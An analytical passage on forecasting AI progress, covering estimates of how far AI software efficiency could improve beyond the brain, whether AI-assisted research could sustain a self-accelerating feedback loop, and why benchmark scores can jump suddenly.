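The last step has several justifications. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and their learning material could be much better. Brains must meet biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Evolution is a blind search, so it probably missed better brain designs.

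Forethought warns that GPT-6 might get more or less out of each operation than a brain does, and says it has less confidence than usual in the note's methods and conclusions. Under the third step, the estimated headroom would fall by one order of magnitude if OpenAI had planned to use only 10²⁸ operations for a model of the same ability, so part of the 12 orders of magnitude reflects how wasteful the projected model would be. The first step leaves out evolution, which gave the brain its structure before any learning began, and an AI developer has to find a substitute for that structure.

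The fourth step is the least certain. It comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said he had interviewed various people about possible improvements beyond the brain and how large they might be, then had others review the results. He also allowed for further fundamental improvements, which one reviewer had suggested there could be, because he did not want the estimate to be biased downwards. He called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative".

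The ceiling is therefore an informed guess, and later evidence could move it by several orders of magnitude in either direction. Carnot's and Shannon's limits follow from a few stated assumptions, but no known law sets the minimum amount of computing a system needs to learn a given skill.

Forethought adds about 6 orders of magnitude for better chips and 5 for making more of them with solar energy collected on Earth. For the second figure, it estimates that AI chips' share of the world's electricity, then 0.1–0.3%, could rise 100-fold and that solar power could multiply the world's energy supply by 3,000. The total of 23 orders of magnitude combines improvements that would happen at very different speeds, since a company can replace its software in a day but covering much of the planet with solar panels would take far longer.

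### How the distance changes the forecast

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how quickly AI is improving. In one, software efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year. Two others, which cover more of the development process, give factors of 3.5 and 10. By another measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The computing used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce.

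At a factor of 3 a year, 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would take 25 years. If growth in training runs is included, effective compute rises about 13-fold a year, and the same improvement would take only 11 years. So even if an AI used up all of Forethought's software headroom overnight, this would count as a jump of roughly 11 to 25 years under AI Impacts' method. That would be a moderate discontinuity because AI was already improving so fast. By this measure, it would be much smaller than the discontinuity from a bridge that opened in New York in 1931.

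The effect of headroom on the date depends on whether progress speeds up along the way. Suppose that the first order of magnitude takes 2.1 years, as it would at a factor of 3 a year, and that each later one takes longer, the same time or less. The 20% changes in this table are invented, and the calculation ignores any slowdown near the ceiling:

| Time for each order of magnitude | Years to cover 9 | Years to cover 12 | Years to cover 15 |
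|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 44 | 83 | 151 |
| The same | 19 | 25 | 31 |
| 20% shorter than the last | 9.1 | 9.8 | 10.1 |

When progress accelerates, increasing the headroom from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude adds only a year to the time needed to reach the limit, although the final system is a million times more efficient. The first three orders of magnitude take half of the ten years. Extra headroom does raise the top speed of progress, since the last order of magnitude takes about four months if there are 9 in total and one month if there are 15. But to predict when an acceleration would become noticeable, a forecaster needs to know about the first few orders of magnitude, which the ceiling hardly affects.

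Davidson and Houlden's forecast is sensitive to the ceiling because they estimate how big an acceleration would be as well as how quick. They ran many simulations, varying the limit across a range of values. In the online discussion, this range was criticized as too narrow, and the same author agreed that the real uncertainty was far greater. He accepted that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. It could also put more on small ones, if the brain is closer to the limit than his interviewees guessed.

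### Is the loop strong enough?

AI can speed up AI research without causing a lasting acceleration, because research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much help AI would have to give. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Effort here means staff and the computing they use for experiments. A 1% rise in effort therefore goes with a 1% rise in efficiency.
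2. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must in turn raise research effort by at least 1%. One whole point must therefore raise it by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive to meet the condition.

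Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude of February 2025, when the benefit of such tools was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

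Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point. People's work is also only one part of research, so doubling an engineer's output does not double the rate of discovery.

The threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 to 10. Putting each into the same formula, with research effort still tripling, gives very different thresholds:

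| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

If the highest estimate, from February 2026, is right, even the 9% figure would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

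The 9% is also an average over a period in which the tools improved greatly. If the last eight points had brought the whole fourfold gain and the first eight none, the recent figure would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them repeated this in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. They called the calibration "very loose" and did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

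Other researchers ask what would happen if AI did all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, and if more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, each round of progress would add more than enough research capacity to produce the next. Forethought thinks the first fully automated systems could then produce dramatically better ones within months, without any extra computing power.

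*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Its model also lets progress in one field raise productivity in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

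The six-year figure depends on those levels of automation and is not a prediction of when companies will achieve them. Growth cannot literally become infinite, and Ord's result about generation times applies to any date a model gives for infinite growth. The simulation is compatible with the 9% estimate because the simulation describes a world in which AI has replaced software researchers, while the estimate describes engineers using AI as a tool.

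Forecasters have also disagreed. In a METR survey published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He was forecasting a different event, since an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress.

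### Where the loop could lose strength

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI already contributes to its own improvement but expects much of the gain to be lost. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that AI does well at research with a single measurable goal, such as reducing a model's errors on a fixed test, but that building a leading model requires balancing many goals at once. By his estimate, over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, software that automatically searched for better model designs caused great excitement but never changed his job.

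He also expects diminishing returns from running more AI agents. A researcher with three or four agents gets far more done, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents could eventually assign tasks to each other, but copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. Experiments also take time and computing, and managers have to decide who gets them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

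Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. This prediction is hard to test unless he names a measure and a scale. He also cites an argument by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that science gets harder as it advances. Allen's evidence is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are weak evidence for this because they poorly predicted improvement in Singh and colleagues' data.

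A shortage of computing could leave most of the software headroom out of reach. Some improvements to AI software help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of computing used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until someone builds more computers. The true relationship is surely less extreme, but any tendency in this direction would make a purely software-driven acceleration slower and shorter.

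Individual pieces of software can have little room for improvement. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. An AI that is good at this kind of optimization might produce a burst of progress and then run out of such improvements, even if AI software as a whole could still improve a trillionfold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

Faster progress in AI research may also have little effect elsewhere. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, but most other work does not. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

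Public opposition is another possible constraint. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. Aircraft speed stopped rising partly because governments no longer wanted to pay for faster aircraft, and AI companies could likewise lose permission to build or the support of their investors.

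### What a perfect score means

Some tests of AI seem to show the kind of jump that the headroom argument predicts. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve, went from near zero to near full marks in about a year. A steady rise in ability can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that all the questions in a test are about equally hard, and that the chance of solving one is

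1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the system's ability minus the difficulty of the questions. If s rises by 8 units a year, starting at −4, the scores are:

| Month | s | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 3 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 88% |
| 12 | 4 | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount every quarter, but the score gains 10 points in the first quarter and 38 in the second. In the following year the score can gain only 2 more points, however much the system improves. On a test whose questions varied more in difficulty, the score would rise more gradually and for longer.

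The choice of tests also makes progress look more sudden. Researchers learn little from questions that existing systems can already answer, so they tend to write new tests that are slightly too hard for current systems. Scores start near zero and rise once systems become able to answer the questions. Researchers then write a harder test, and scores start near zero again.

A test's maximum score is not a physical limit either. Two systems with perfect scores may differ greatly in ability, because the scores show only that both can answer the questions on the test. The highest achievable score can also be below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

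Some tasks have a ceiling close to what people can achieve. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a careful child. Lambert thinks AI writing has levelled off for the related reason that readers disagree about what is good. An AI far more intelligent than a person would do little better than a person at such tasks. Muehlhauser's "highest level of intelligence allowed by physics" is therefore hard to use as a ceiling until someone says which tasks it covers and how to score them.

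### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large discontinuity in AI convincing enough to raise its probability above the very low base rate for all technologies, though it considers the matter open. It last updated this assessment in May 2020, before most of the evidence about AI's contribution to AI research existed. The assessment also concerns sudden jumps in progress, and a feedback loop could accelerate progress without causing one. Whether the base rate applies to AI depends on how closely AI resembles the technologies used to calculate it.

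The most important difference between AI and past technologies is that AI can do AI research. Better engines and taller skyscrapers did not help design their successors. Computers are the nearest precedent because chip designers rely on them, but chip progress still needed ever more researchers. The feedback loop in AI is more direct, since writing code and choosing experiments are large parts of the research and AI now does both. In one comparison by Anthropic, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On longer optimization problems, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still often fail at complex debugging.

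Software is also easy to copy, which mainly speeds up adoption. A new AI model can run on existing computers as soon as its training ends, while the first ocean-going diesel freighter came fourteen years after the test of Diesel's engine. Copying raises the best performance only if the copies do useful research, and they need chips to run on. Anyone could also copy turbo codes, but the power they saved equaled at most eight years of earlier progress, partly because so little headroom remained.

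A technology can start far above the previous record, as the Atlantic telegraph did, if its first working version is already powerful. This seems less likely for AI now than it did when no machine had general abilities. Language models already do a wide range of mental work, so a more capable system will probably be compared with models released shortly before it rather than with no AI. A new method could still make an unusually large improvement on those models.

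The brain proves that physics allows general intelligence. Engineers in 1930 had no such proof for a nuclear bomb, so it is more reasonable to expect human-level AI now than it was to expect a bomb then. But a working example does not necessarily reveal a usable method. Eddington explained in 1920 that the sun runs on fusion, yet no power plant does, because stars confine their fuel with a gravitational pull that no machine can reproduce. AI developers have done better than fusion engineers without copying the brain closely. The brain is also an example only of human intelligence, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to go further.
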